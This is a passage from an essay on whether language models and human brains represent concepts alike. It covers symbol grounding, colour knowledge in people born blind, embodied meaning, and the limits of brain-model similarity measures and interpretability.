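average for "the dog bit the man" = (dog + agent + bit + man + patient) / 3

average for "the man bit the dog" = (man + agent + bit + dog + patient) / 3

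The two averages are identical even though the model has assigned the roles perfectly. Real activations also contain other information, so their averages would not match exactly. But a fairer test would compare the brain with the activations for each word, or with whatever part of the model determines its answer about who bit whom. It should also use newer models, since the most recent one in the study was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

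### Prediction within phrases

People understand a sentence one word at a time, grouping the words into phrases as they go. In "the old dog chased the cat", "the old dog" is a phrase, but "dog chased" is not. In a 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience*, Jiajie Zou, David Poeppel and Nai Ding tested whether this grouping affects how the brain predicts what comes next.

In *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension*, Zou, Poeppel and Ding (2025) measured how strongly brain activity followed the surprisal of each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, such as "dog" or the plural "-s". Surprisal is −log *p*, the same quantity used as the penalty in training a language model. In three MEG experiments, the response to surprisal was stronger for morphemes within a phrase than for those just across a boundary. The response also depended on how certain the boundary was. They found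 the same pattern in recordings from electrodes implanted in people listening to English stories.

The Ernst Strüngmann Institute (2026), where part of the team works, explains this as a compromise. Working memory is limited, so the brain predicts precisely within a phrase and saves effort at the phrase's edge. The experiments measured the brain's word predictions and show that their precision depends on sentence structure. The institute's conclusion that the brain is not a next-word-prediction machine therefore goes too far if it means that the brain does not predict words.

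Language models may also be sensitive to phrases. *Beyond next-word prediction* reports that how words combine into phrases affects how well models and brain activity match over time. But training penalizes a language model's prediction errors equally on both sides of a phrase boundary, so it does not encourage less accurate predictions there.

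## Whether concepts need experience of the world

Many philosophers think concepts must connect to the world as well as combine with one another. Researchers call a concept's connection to perception, action or feeling its grounding. A child can learn "dog" while a dog licks her hand, but a language model trained only on text can learn it only from other words. Whether the model could have the concept depends on what meaning is and how much a learner can recover about the world from text.

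### A dictionary and an octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters the learner doesn't understand. Harnad thought this would be difficult for an adult but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their experience of the world. But he thought nobody could learn a first language this way.

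His solution was to connect some words directly to perception. A system would first form copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes a horse casts on the eye. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from mules and anything else it might confuse with them, and attach the name "horse" to those features. Once some words are connected to perception in this way, others can be learned from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes".

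*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He suggested that neural networks might learn the perceptual features. But a network trained only on text receives arbitrary tokens, so it seems to be in much the same position as the dictionary's reader.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) made the argument about language models directly. They imagine two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, then cuts it and poses as one of the speakers. It manages small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply often followed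 similar messages. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the word "sticks" with any object.

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate.
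2. A system trained only on text receives only the expressions.
3. No system can work out the other half of the pairs from the expressions alone, however many it receives.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from pairs of sentences labelled to show that one follows from the other. Most current chatbots have had some training of this kind, so the argument does not fully apply to them.

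The weakest part of the story is the claim that the octopus couldn't help with the bear. Bender and Koller put the woman's question to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!", but current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Their success alone doesn't refute the argument, since a chatbot could base its advice on what people have written without connecting "bear" to any animal. But it suggests that useful answers are a poor test of grounding.

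### Meaning as a role among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Their best example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and people would still recognise them as stamps, because someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get it delivered. People can also think about an accordion the size of an aphid, although no such accordion exists for the words to refer to.

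On this view, the octopus's concept of a coconut lacks some parts, such as what a coconut looks like, but may include many others. Piantadosi and Hill still treat reference as one aspect of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts but not others.

Piantadosi and Hill's examples are slightly unfair to Bender and Koller, who accept that speakers can communicate about abstract or imaginary things. But Piantadosi and Hill also dispute the third premise. They argue that because human thought produced the text, the text should contain clues about how people's concepts relate to one another, just as the moon's movements contain clues about gravity.

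A small example with made-up numbers shows that relations can sometimes even reveal what words refer to. Suppose a model has learned from text that orange lies between red and yellow, at a distance of 1 from red and 2 from yellow. It then receives three unlabelled patches of colour and measures how different they look:

| Words | Distance | Patches | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | P and Q | 1 |
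| Orange and yellow | 2 | Q and R | 2 |
| Red and yellow | 3 | P and R | 3 |

Only one matching preserves all three distances, so P must be red, Q orange and R yellow. If orange were exactly halfway between red and yellow, the model could not work out which patch was red and which was yellow until someone named one of those two patches.

Piantadosi and Hill cite real cases of both kinds. Researchers have matched word vectors from two languages without a dictionary, and language models could align their arrangement of concepts with the real one after a few examples. This casts doubt on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model learns from English text and from photographs but never sees which words go with which photographs. They think the model could not answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping. It might be able to if its arrangement of words is similar enough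 to its arrangement of photographs. The octopus would still fail, because it has no coconuts or pictures of coconuts to match with its words.

One weakness of the conceptual-role reply is that much of the evidence for it concerns which words a model treats as similar. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that conceptual-role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. Experiments like the swap of "spider" for "ant" inside Claude provide better evidence. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the reply even for logical words such as "and", which fit the theory best.

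Some philosophers accept the first premise and reject only the third. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that language models may inherit reference from that community in a similar way. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

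Everyone in this dispute can agree that the octopus would not recognise a coconut, but it might still draw inferences and form thoughts about coconuts. How much of this it could do is an empirical question, and researchers can look for evidence by studying people who lack one kind of experience.

### What people born blind know about colour

In 1690 the philosopher John Locke described a blind man who thought scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke's successors often assumed that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow, but only as an arbitrary fact.

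People born blind know a good deal about sight and colour. In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman reported that a blind girl called Kelli understood and used "look", "see" and words such as "green" at about the same age as sighted children. Blind adults distinguish "sparkle" from "flash" by how bright and how regular the light is. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* reports that a team at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind expect two bananas to be the same colour and understand why. Memorising a list of colours would not be enough to make this inference about kinds of thing.

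*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), by Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues, looked for colour knowledge in the brains of blind and sighted people. Blind people can learn about colour only through language and reasoning, whereas sighted people can also learn about it by looking. The team found that a region in the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe carried colour knowledge in both groups, so the knowledge there does not depend on sight. Other regions carried colour knowledge only in sighted people. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, identify one of them as the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, and say that it relies on visual experience of colour.

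The area that both groups share is in the same lobe as the hub in the hub-and-spoke account, but higher than the part that best predicts loss of knowledge in semantic dementia. The shared area is closely connected to the language network. *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind* found that this part of the lobe also supports blind people's concepts of things they cannot perceive, such as rainbows.

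Blind people might still ground colours in their other senses, like Locke's blind man, who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* considers this possibility and describes a study in which people judged how similar colours are, such as red and yellow. Brain activity reflected these similarities in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related areas of the upper temporal lobe of blind people. This favours the view that blind people rely on language rather than sound, although the auditory cortex is close to those areas, which makes a role for sound harder to rule out.

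In sighted people, the two kinds of colour knowledge seem to work together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, scanned 33 stroke patients who looked at grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each was normally red. The team measured how strongly things of similar colour produced similar activity in the visual cortex, after allowing for their shape and general meaning. This effect was weaker in patients with more damage to the fibres between the visual cortex and the language area in the left anterior temporal lobe. Those patients also knew less about the colours of objects, even though the strokes had largely spared the visual area itself.

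However, some such knowledge does not require language. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) report in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* that macaques' brains represent the colours of familiar objects, although macaques have no developed language.

So language can supply facts about colour, the relations between colours and the ability to reason about them, but it does not seem to supply the form of colour knowledge that sighted people have in their visual cortex. Blind people's knowledge of colour is good evidence against the idea that each concept needs its own sensory experience. It is much weaker evidence that a language model could do without any, because blind people still touch bananas, hear traffic and talk with others about things they both know. They learn colour words as Harnad's codebreaker learns Chinese, with a great deal of grounded knowledge already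 in place.

### Word meaning and the body

Embodied accounts of meaning hold that people understand words partly by re-creating perceptions and actions, so understanding "kick" would involve some of the brain activity used in kicking. In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues found that reading words for actions of the face, arms and legs activated parts of the motor cortex close to those that control the same body parts. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* cites evidence that action words also make matching movements easier to perform, and that words for colour and motion activate visual areas.

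But activity in the motor cortex need not be part of a word's meaning. Someone may understand "kick" first and then imagine a kick. A brain region can also be active during a task that doesn't require it. The language network is active when healthy people judge drawings of events, but S.A. and P.R. could judge them without most of that network.

*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* distinguishes three possibilities: re-creating an action might be necessary for understanding the word for it, might help without being necessary, or might do neither. To decide between them, researchers have to disrupt the activity or study people who lack it. Pobric's parietal stimulation, for example, slowed the naming of objects that people handle but caused no extra mistakes. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor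 but not sensorimotor features*, cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs the processing of action words. Blind people's understanding of "sparkle" suggests that re-creating a sight is not necessary even for a word about light. Together, this evidence best fits the second possibility, that sensory and motor activity helps but is often not essential.

The sensory areas are not sufficient either. Liu and colleagues note that people with semantic dementia have severe trouble with the colours of objects, even in tests without words, although their sensory areas are relatively intact.

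### What models know about sensing and moving

Qihui Xu and colleagues tested how much of people's sensory and motor knowledge language models can recover. (Qihui Xu was not on the team that studied concepts inferred from definitions.) They used existing ratings of about 4,442 words. People had rated each word on seven properties that do not directly concern the senses, such as how pleasant or exciting its meaning is. People had also rated how much they experience it through each of six senses, including sensation inside the body, and through movements of five body parts.

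In 2023 and later, the team put the same questions to two models from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two from Google, PaLM and Gemini. The models objected that they had no bodies, so the team asked how much human beings experience each thing. They compared the ratings in two ways. First, they compared each model with individual people by representational similarity analysis. Second, they asked whether a model agreed with individual people less well than those people agreed with one another:

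| | Non-sensory ratings | Sensory ratings | Motor ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to a person, OpenAI models | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Average similarity to a person, Google models | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Comparisons with no evidence that the model agreed less well | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models recover non-sensory knowledge best and motor knowledge worst. They suggest that motor knowledge is hardest to recover because people seldom describe their movements in writing, or because it depends more on having a body. The pattern is convincing, but the sensory gap varies greatly between models. On the first measure, it was tiny for OpenAI's models. On the second, GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on sensory and motor ratings.

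GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. To find out whether images helped, the researchers first measured how closely people's ratings of each property followed their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a thing is to imagine, and close to zero for taste. The models trained on images improved most on the properties closest to vision. Closeness to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Ratings for touch improved too, although neither model was trained on touch. People learn about shape through both sight and touch, so training on one sense may help with another.

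This fits the idea that images ground a model's concepts, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4. DeepSeek trained V3 on text alone, so better learning from text may explain part of the improvement.

### What comes to mind for an abstract word

A rating task specifies which aspect of a concept to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested what models produce without that cue. They asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another language model sorted the answers into four groups: sensory and motor content, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal associations. For "art", a colourful painting would count as sensory and a feeling of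 awe as emotional.

The team calculated what share of each word's answers fell into each group, and how closely those shares rose and fell across words in step with people's. They found a much larger gap than in the rating task, in which people and models had scored 751 nouns on 14 properties:

| | Best model | Agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers, 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | About 0.97 |
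| Free answers, 236 other abstract words | 0.33 | About 0.91 |
| Ratings, 751 nouns | 0.76 | About 0.89 |

Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. They resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models did better on ratings but not reliably better on free answers. When people re-sorted the answers of three models by hand, the average correlation changed by only about 0.01, so the automatic sorting does not explain the gap between models and people.

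Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models contain much of the relevant knowledge but do not use it as people do. They support this with sparse autoencoders trained on two small Gemma models. Some features correlated with people's ratings for sensory, emotional and social content, often at 0.6 to 0.8. When the team strengthened a social feature, the model listed more social properties.

The gap is harder to interpret because the human figures compare group averages, which one person's four answers would match less closely. Developers also train chatbots to give helpful, general answers, so a model asked about justice may produce something like a dictionary entry even if it represents the anger people feel at injustice. The result is strong evidence that models answer differently from people, but weaker evidence that their concepts lack emotional content.

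### What other kinds of training could add

A model trained on captioned photographs can pick out a coconut, which the octopus could not do. But a photograph doesn't show how heavy a coconut is or how hard it is to open. Audio recordings could add the sound of one hitting the ground. Training a robot could connect movements with their results. This might add the most, since models did worst on motor ratings.

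Xu and colleagues mention Whisper, which processes speech, and RT-2, which controls robots, as steps in this direction. Their tests covered only text and images, so they do not show whether sound or movement would bring a model's concepts closer to people's. Piantadosi and Hill describe two gaps that images do not fill. The models they discuss could not simulate how their own actions would change a situation, and they lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words.

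*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes human perception, memory and action as organised from the standpoint of a body with feelings. It separates agency, which includes planning and communicating, from experience, which includes hunger and pain, and points out that having agency does not imply having experience. Training a model in a robot that handles coconuts might improve its agency without giving it any experience of hunger, since the robot does not need to eat.

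It is hard to test what feeling sensations inside the body, such as hunger, adds to a concept. For colour, researchers could compare blind people with sighted ones, but there is no obvious group of people who have never felt hungry. Xu's team looked at which words GPT-4 and people link to these sensations. They found no evidence that GPT-4 agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other, so text evidently contains a lot of information about hunger.

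## What similarity can and cannot show

GPT-4's judgements about hunger resemble people's, although GPT-4 has never been hungry, so two systems can give similar results for different reasons. This matters for most comparisons of brains with language models, because researchers usually measure a similarity first and then have to explain it.

### From shared structure to shared concepts

The case for a deep likeness between brains and models usually takes this form:

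1. Brains and language models share measurable structure.
2. The best explanation is that they compute in the same way.
3. So they represent concepts alike.

There is good evidence for some shared structure. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023 and concluded that models and brains may share abstract representational structure. Parra again found a match between them, using new measures of similarity. But confounds inflate many brain scores, and a few dozen directions in a model's activations can account for most of a match, so the shared structure may be a small part of what either system represents.

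Nastase and colleagues made the most careful case for shared computation in the journal *Neuron* in October 2026. They argue that brains and models share two principles. Both represent language in what they call a population code, a distributed code in which meaning depends on how patterns of activity relate to one another. Both also learn statistical patterns in context instead of explicit rules. For example, English speakers say "he made her sad" and "he drove her crazy", but not "he drove her sad". A network learns this the same way it learns regular grammar, though a grammarian might look for a rule that explains it.

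Some of their best evidence comes from Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Researchers recorded about 100 hours of natural conversation from patients with implanted electrodes. Whisper's early, acoustic embeddings predicted activity in sensory and motor regions, and its contextual word embeddings best predicted activity in higher-level language areas. Both predicted activity far better than lists of phonemes or parts of speech did. Many electrodes responded to a mixture of speech sounds and meaning, which is hard to explain if the brain processes the two separately.

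Nastase and colleagues accept that such a match does not by itself show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. They make the narrower claim that brains and models have converged on a similar "representational format", the population code. This claim is easier to defend but less informative about concepts. By their account, population codes are found almost everywhere in the brain, including in areas that control movement, so a brain and a model could both use one and still arrange dogs, wolves and cars quite differently. Concept cells also fit poorly with the claim, though Nastase and colleagues suggest that making language models' activity sparser might help resolve that tension.

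### A match without a mechanism

In *No country for old linguists*, Murphy (2026) replied to an early version of Nastase and colleagues' article in September. He finds their criticism of dividing language into separate brain areas persuasive, but argues that a match can constrain hypotheses about a mechanism and cannot identify the mechanism itself. He also objects that they move from their narrow claim to a much bolder one, that language models provide a "fully mechanistic model" of language.

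This is partly fair. In context, the phrase accurately describes the language model as a working system that produces language. But the article also concludes that the models' success comes from the same computational principles that govern brains, while acknowledging that a match alone cannot establish this.

A made-up example shows how a perfect match can arise between systems that work differently. Two shop tills process the same basket. Till A keeps a running total, while till B stores each price and adds them up only when the customer pays:

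| Item scanned | Till A | Till B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread, $3 | 3 | (3, 0, 0) |
| Milk, $2 | 5 | (3, 2, 0) |
| Cheese, $6 | 11 | (3, 2, 6) |

An encoding model that gives each of till B's numbers a weight of 1 will predict till A's state perfectly for any basket. The addition happens in the regression, since till B has not added anything at this stage. To discover the difference, someone would have to look up the price of the milk on both tills, or notice that till B takes longer to total a big basket.

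Language models and people may differ in a similar way. Nastase and colleagues point out that most current models keep exact access to thousands of earlier tokens, whereas a listener must condense each piece of speech before the next arrives. A regression could still find a match between the models and the brain despite this difference.

Murphy distinguishes logical, causal and computational forms of underdetermination, where the evidence fits more than one explanation. The tills illustrate the computational form, since the same information is compatible with different procedures. The logical form is more general, because a shared mechanism would produce a match but a match might also have other causes. The causal form arises because a state can carry information that the system never uses.

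The problem remains even when researchers have access to both systems. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) note in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* that standard measures can show whether two language models have a similar geometry, but not why.

Training a model to match the brain does not show that the two represent concepts in the same way. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to give 627 sentences the same geometry as people's fMRI responses to them. This training raised its similarity score from 0.095 to 0.337. But when the researchers shuffled the brain responses among the sentences, so that the model trained on the wrong ones, the score still reached 0.31. Merlin and Toneva did find that training models to predict brain activity less accurately made them worse at language. That is causal evidence about the models, but nobody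 altered a brain to test for the same effect.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, presents the experiment with swapped sentences as evidence that models organise meaning quite differently from people. But its sentence vectors may have left out role information that the models had and could use.

### The same world and the same texts

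Brains and language models may represent concepts similarly because both learn about the same world, just as a map of an island surveyed on foot will look like one drawn from satellite photographs because both show the same coast. For example, dogs resemble wolves more than they resemble cars, and what people write about them reflects this, so any good learner should pick it up, however it works.

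Minyoung Huh and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as artificial networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text or images. To test this, they gave captions from Wikipedia to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. For each of about 1,000 pairs, they found the ten captions that a language model placed nearest to the pair's caption and the ten pictures that a vision model placed nearest to its picture. They then counted how many of those captions and pictures belonged to the same pairs.

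Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the best reached only about 16%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Huh and colleagues said they did not know whether this was weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

They also offered a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Under idealised conditions, one common kind of training makes the similarity between a network's representations of two things approach the logarithm of how many times more often those things occur together than chance would predict. This quantity depends on the data, not on the network's design, and is close to the score in Haga's model of maps and concepts.

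Later work has weakened the evidence for the hypothesis. In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some similarity measures rise simply because networks are bigger. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, though which items were close neighbours still matched to some extent across networks. Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between text and image models falls substantially when the collection grows from about a thousand items to millions. A spaniel's nearest neighbours may be any other dogs in a collection of a thousand pictures, but they will mostly be spaniels in similar poses when there are millions. So text and image models may mainly have broad categories in common.

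Even broad agreement of this sort could produce much of the match between models and brains. Huth's static embeddings predicted activity in large parts of the cortex without a neural network, and the order of Mamba's layers matched the order of the brain's responses despite Mamba's unusual design.

Training data seems to matter as well. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain–LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared seven models with fMRI data from 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The match followed the languages the models were mostly trained on, and a model trained mainly on Chinese best matched Chinese speakers. This fits the idea that a match comes from shared regularities. But it doesn't rule out a shared way of computing, because a system that computes that way might still work well only in a language it had learned.

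Regularities in language can look like a mental process. Some of the evidence that listeners predict words comes from encoding models that detect a word in brain activity before the person hears it. Antonello explains in *Language Models* that this early signal may come from the statistical structure of language. "Butter" often follows "peanut", so activity in response to "peanut" will help a regression identify "butter" even if the listener predicts nothing. Inés Schönmann and colleagues found the same apparent prediction when they analysed the sound of the speech instead of brain activity, although a sound recording cannot predict anything. Nastase and colleagues reply that the signal remains after researchers remove common word pairs and the influence of earlier words, but they accept that its nature is still disputed.

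Brains and models could absorb the same regularities and also compute in similar ways. Nastase and colleagues attribute the convergence partly to a shared language. But if the regularities alone can produce a match, the match is poor evidence that brains and models compute in similar ways.

That weakens the argument for likeness less than it may seem. If a person and a model have both learned that dogs resemble wolves, their concepts of a dog contain some of the same information, whatever mechanism each uses. So it is partly true that they represent concepts alike, even if the claim about computing is false. But sharing information doesn't show that they store, retrieve or acquire it in the same way.

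### Comparing systems that nobody fully understands

At the opposite extreme, some sceptics argue that no comparison is possible, because nobody knows how brains form concepts and nobody can compare two things without knowing what both are.

The first claim is close to the truth, because neuroscientists know something about how brains learn but not enough to describe how a concept forms. But a comparison doesn't have to cover everything. In Marr's terms, researchers can compare two systems at one level while another remains unknown. For example, a teacher could tell from Ann's and Ben's timing that they add differently without knowing anything about their neurons.

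Lappin describes a comparison of this kind, in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. It involved no recordings from neurons. The ratings of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correlated at 0.84 with people's when the sentences appeared alone. Earlier work had found that people's ratings move towards the middle of the scale when they read a passage before the sentence, but hardly do so when they see a picture instead. Qwen's ratings moved towards the middle after a picture too. One explanation is that people can set a picture aside when they judge a sentence, while the model keeps it as part of the context.

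Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, think that both enthusiasts and sceptics wrongly treat explanation as all or nothing. They distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it does happen. One of their examples is a simulation by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which there are two types of counter on a grid and each counter moves until, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own type. The grid becomes segregated, which shows that segregation does not require strong prejudice, but not that any real city became segregated this way.

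Language models can be used in the same way in the study of concepts. Llama's arrangement of concepts shows that something close to the human one can come from text. This undermines the claim that such an arrangement requires a body but, as the sceptics rightly say, it doesn't show how children acquire theirs. Nobody can currently show that models form concepts as brains do, or rule out that they do so at some level.

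### Full access to a model, and what it is worth

Researchers know far more about what happens inside a model than inside a brain. Llama 3.1 8B computes 4,096 numbers for each token at each of its 32 layers, and researchers can read or change all 131,072. Yan and Hayden studied 498 hippocampal neurons from 15 patients, about 33 per patient, or roughly one in every 2.6 billion of a patient's neurons.

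As a result, a finding about language models often has no counterpart in research on the brain, and vice versa. Researchers swapped the concept "spider" for "ant" in Claude, but nobody can do this in a person's brain, so the lack of a comparable result for people doesn't mean that their brains work differently.

Nastase and colleagues say that language models are not black boxes because they are "fully transparent". That is true of access to open models. Whether it brings understanding is another matter, as Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed in 2017 with *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*

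"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, as it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. All 3,510 of the chip's transistors could be observed, and engineers already knew exactly how it worked.

In one test, they disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn. This made no difference for 1,565 of them, stopped all three games for 1,560, and stopped only one or two games for the remaining 385. Transistors carry out small operations, such as part of an addition, which a program may or may not need. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of its parts were dedicated to a single game, such as *Donkey Kong*. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the last pixel on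 the screen, although none of them had the function of representing brightness. The methods found real patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

The comparison is a little unfair to interpretability research. Jonas and Kording mostly observed or disabled transistors, while researchers studying Claude replaced one specific piece of information with another and predicted the new answer. But those experiments work best on short questions that researchers choose in advance, and the features that sparse autoencoders produce still depend on the size of their dictionary. The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* compares trained models with mice and fruit flies, because nobody built the models to test a theory and researchers must first discover what they compute.

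*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) responds to the complaint that comparing models with brains merely relates one black box to another. It uses sparse features from a model to predict brain activity. A successful prediction is easier to interpret when it relies on a feature with a clear meaning than when it relies on 4,096 unlabelled numbers, but it still does not show whether the brain or the model uses that feature.

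### What would count as a mechanistic match

Suzuki and Sugawara set two conditions, based on work by Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. A model must take the same type of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour. Its internal workings must also correspond to those of the brain at a suitable level of abstraction, which they call transform similarity. They argue that current language models do not yet meet these conditions. Applied to concepts, the conditions suggest more specific standards:

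| Standard | Data it would require |
|---|---|
| The model makes the same choices and errors as people, given the same input | Behaviour and response times, with no brain recordings |
| It predicts brain activity where rival models disagree, after controls for simpler variables | Repeated recordings with items chosen to separate the models |
| Its intermediate states occur in the same order as the brain's | Recordings from many neurons in several connected regions, to the millisecond |
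| Changing a state has the same effect on later states and answers | A way to produce a chosen pattern of activity in human neurons |
| It acquires a new concept through the same stages | Recordings of the same neurons before, during and after learning |

Researchers can already test the first standard, although models that receive text tokens do not get the same input as a listener. Whisper comes closer because it receives sound. Researchers attempted to test the second standard in the experiment with swapped sentences, and the small effects show that such tests require a lot of data.

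The difference between the third and the fourth is easy to miss. Suppose recordings showed that someone who hears "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs" represents spiders and then the number eight, as Claude does. The spider state might still play no part in producing the answer. The person could have learned the phrase as a riddle and recalled "eight" directly, while also thinking of a spider. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the spider state and see whether the answer changed.

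Implanted electrodes can stimulate the human brain, but each pulse affects many neurons at once. Researchers can activate neurons more selectively in mice. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues used light to reactivate hippocampal neurons that had been active while mice learned to fear a place, and the mice froze in a different, harmless place. This is still far from replacing one concept with another and checking which inferences change.

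The fifth standard is the furthest from being met. Electrodes usually stay in a patient for a week or two, but a child may take years to form a concept of an animal. Researchers could start with a simpler concept, such as an invented category that adults learn in a few days.

No model has to meet these standards in every detail. Requiring synapses, for example, would exclude every computer program before anyone ran a test. Researchers need to say in advance at which level they expect a match, so that failing to find one counts against them.

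### Understanding and conscious experience

If understanding dogs means recognising them, drawing the right inferences and applying what one knows to new cases, then likeness to a human brain is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A machine with very different concepts might do all of this well, while one with a humanlike arrangement of words might fail to use it, as models did with the grid of words they had learned from a prompt. Tests of inference would therefore matter more than brain scores. Some think understanding also requires contact with the world, and a similar arrangement of concepts cannot show that a machine has such contact.

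Similar concepts imply even less about conscious experience. People can represent meanings without being aware of them. When a word appears for a few hundredths of a second between meaningless patterns, people often report seeing no word, yet they respond faster to a related word afterwards. In Niediek's study, concept cells fired together during slow-wave sleep, and people woken from that stage usually report little or no experience. A model could therefore represent a dog much as a brain does without being conscious. The workspace that Gurnee's team found in Claude bears more directly on the question, but global workspace theory is disputed.
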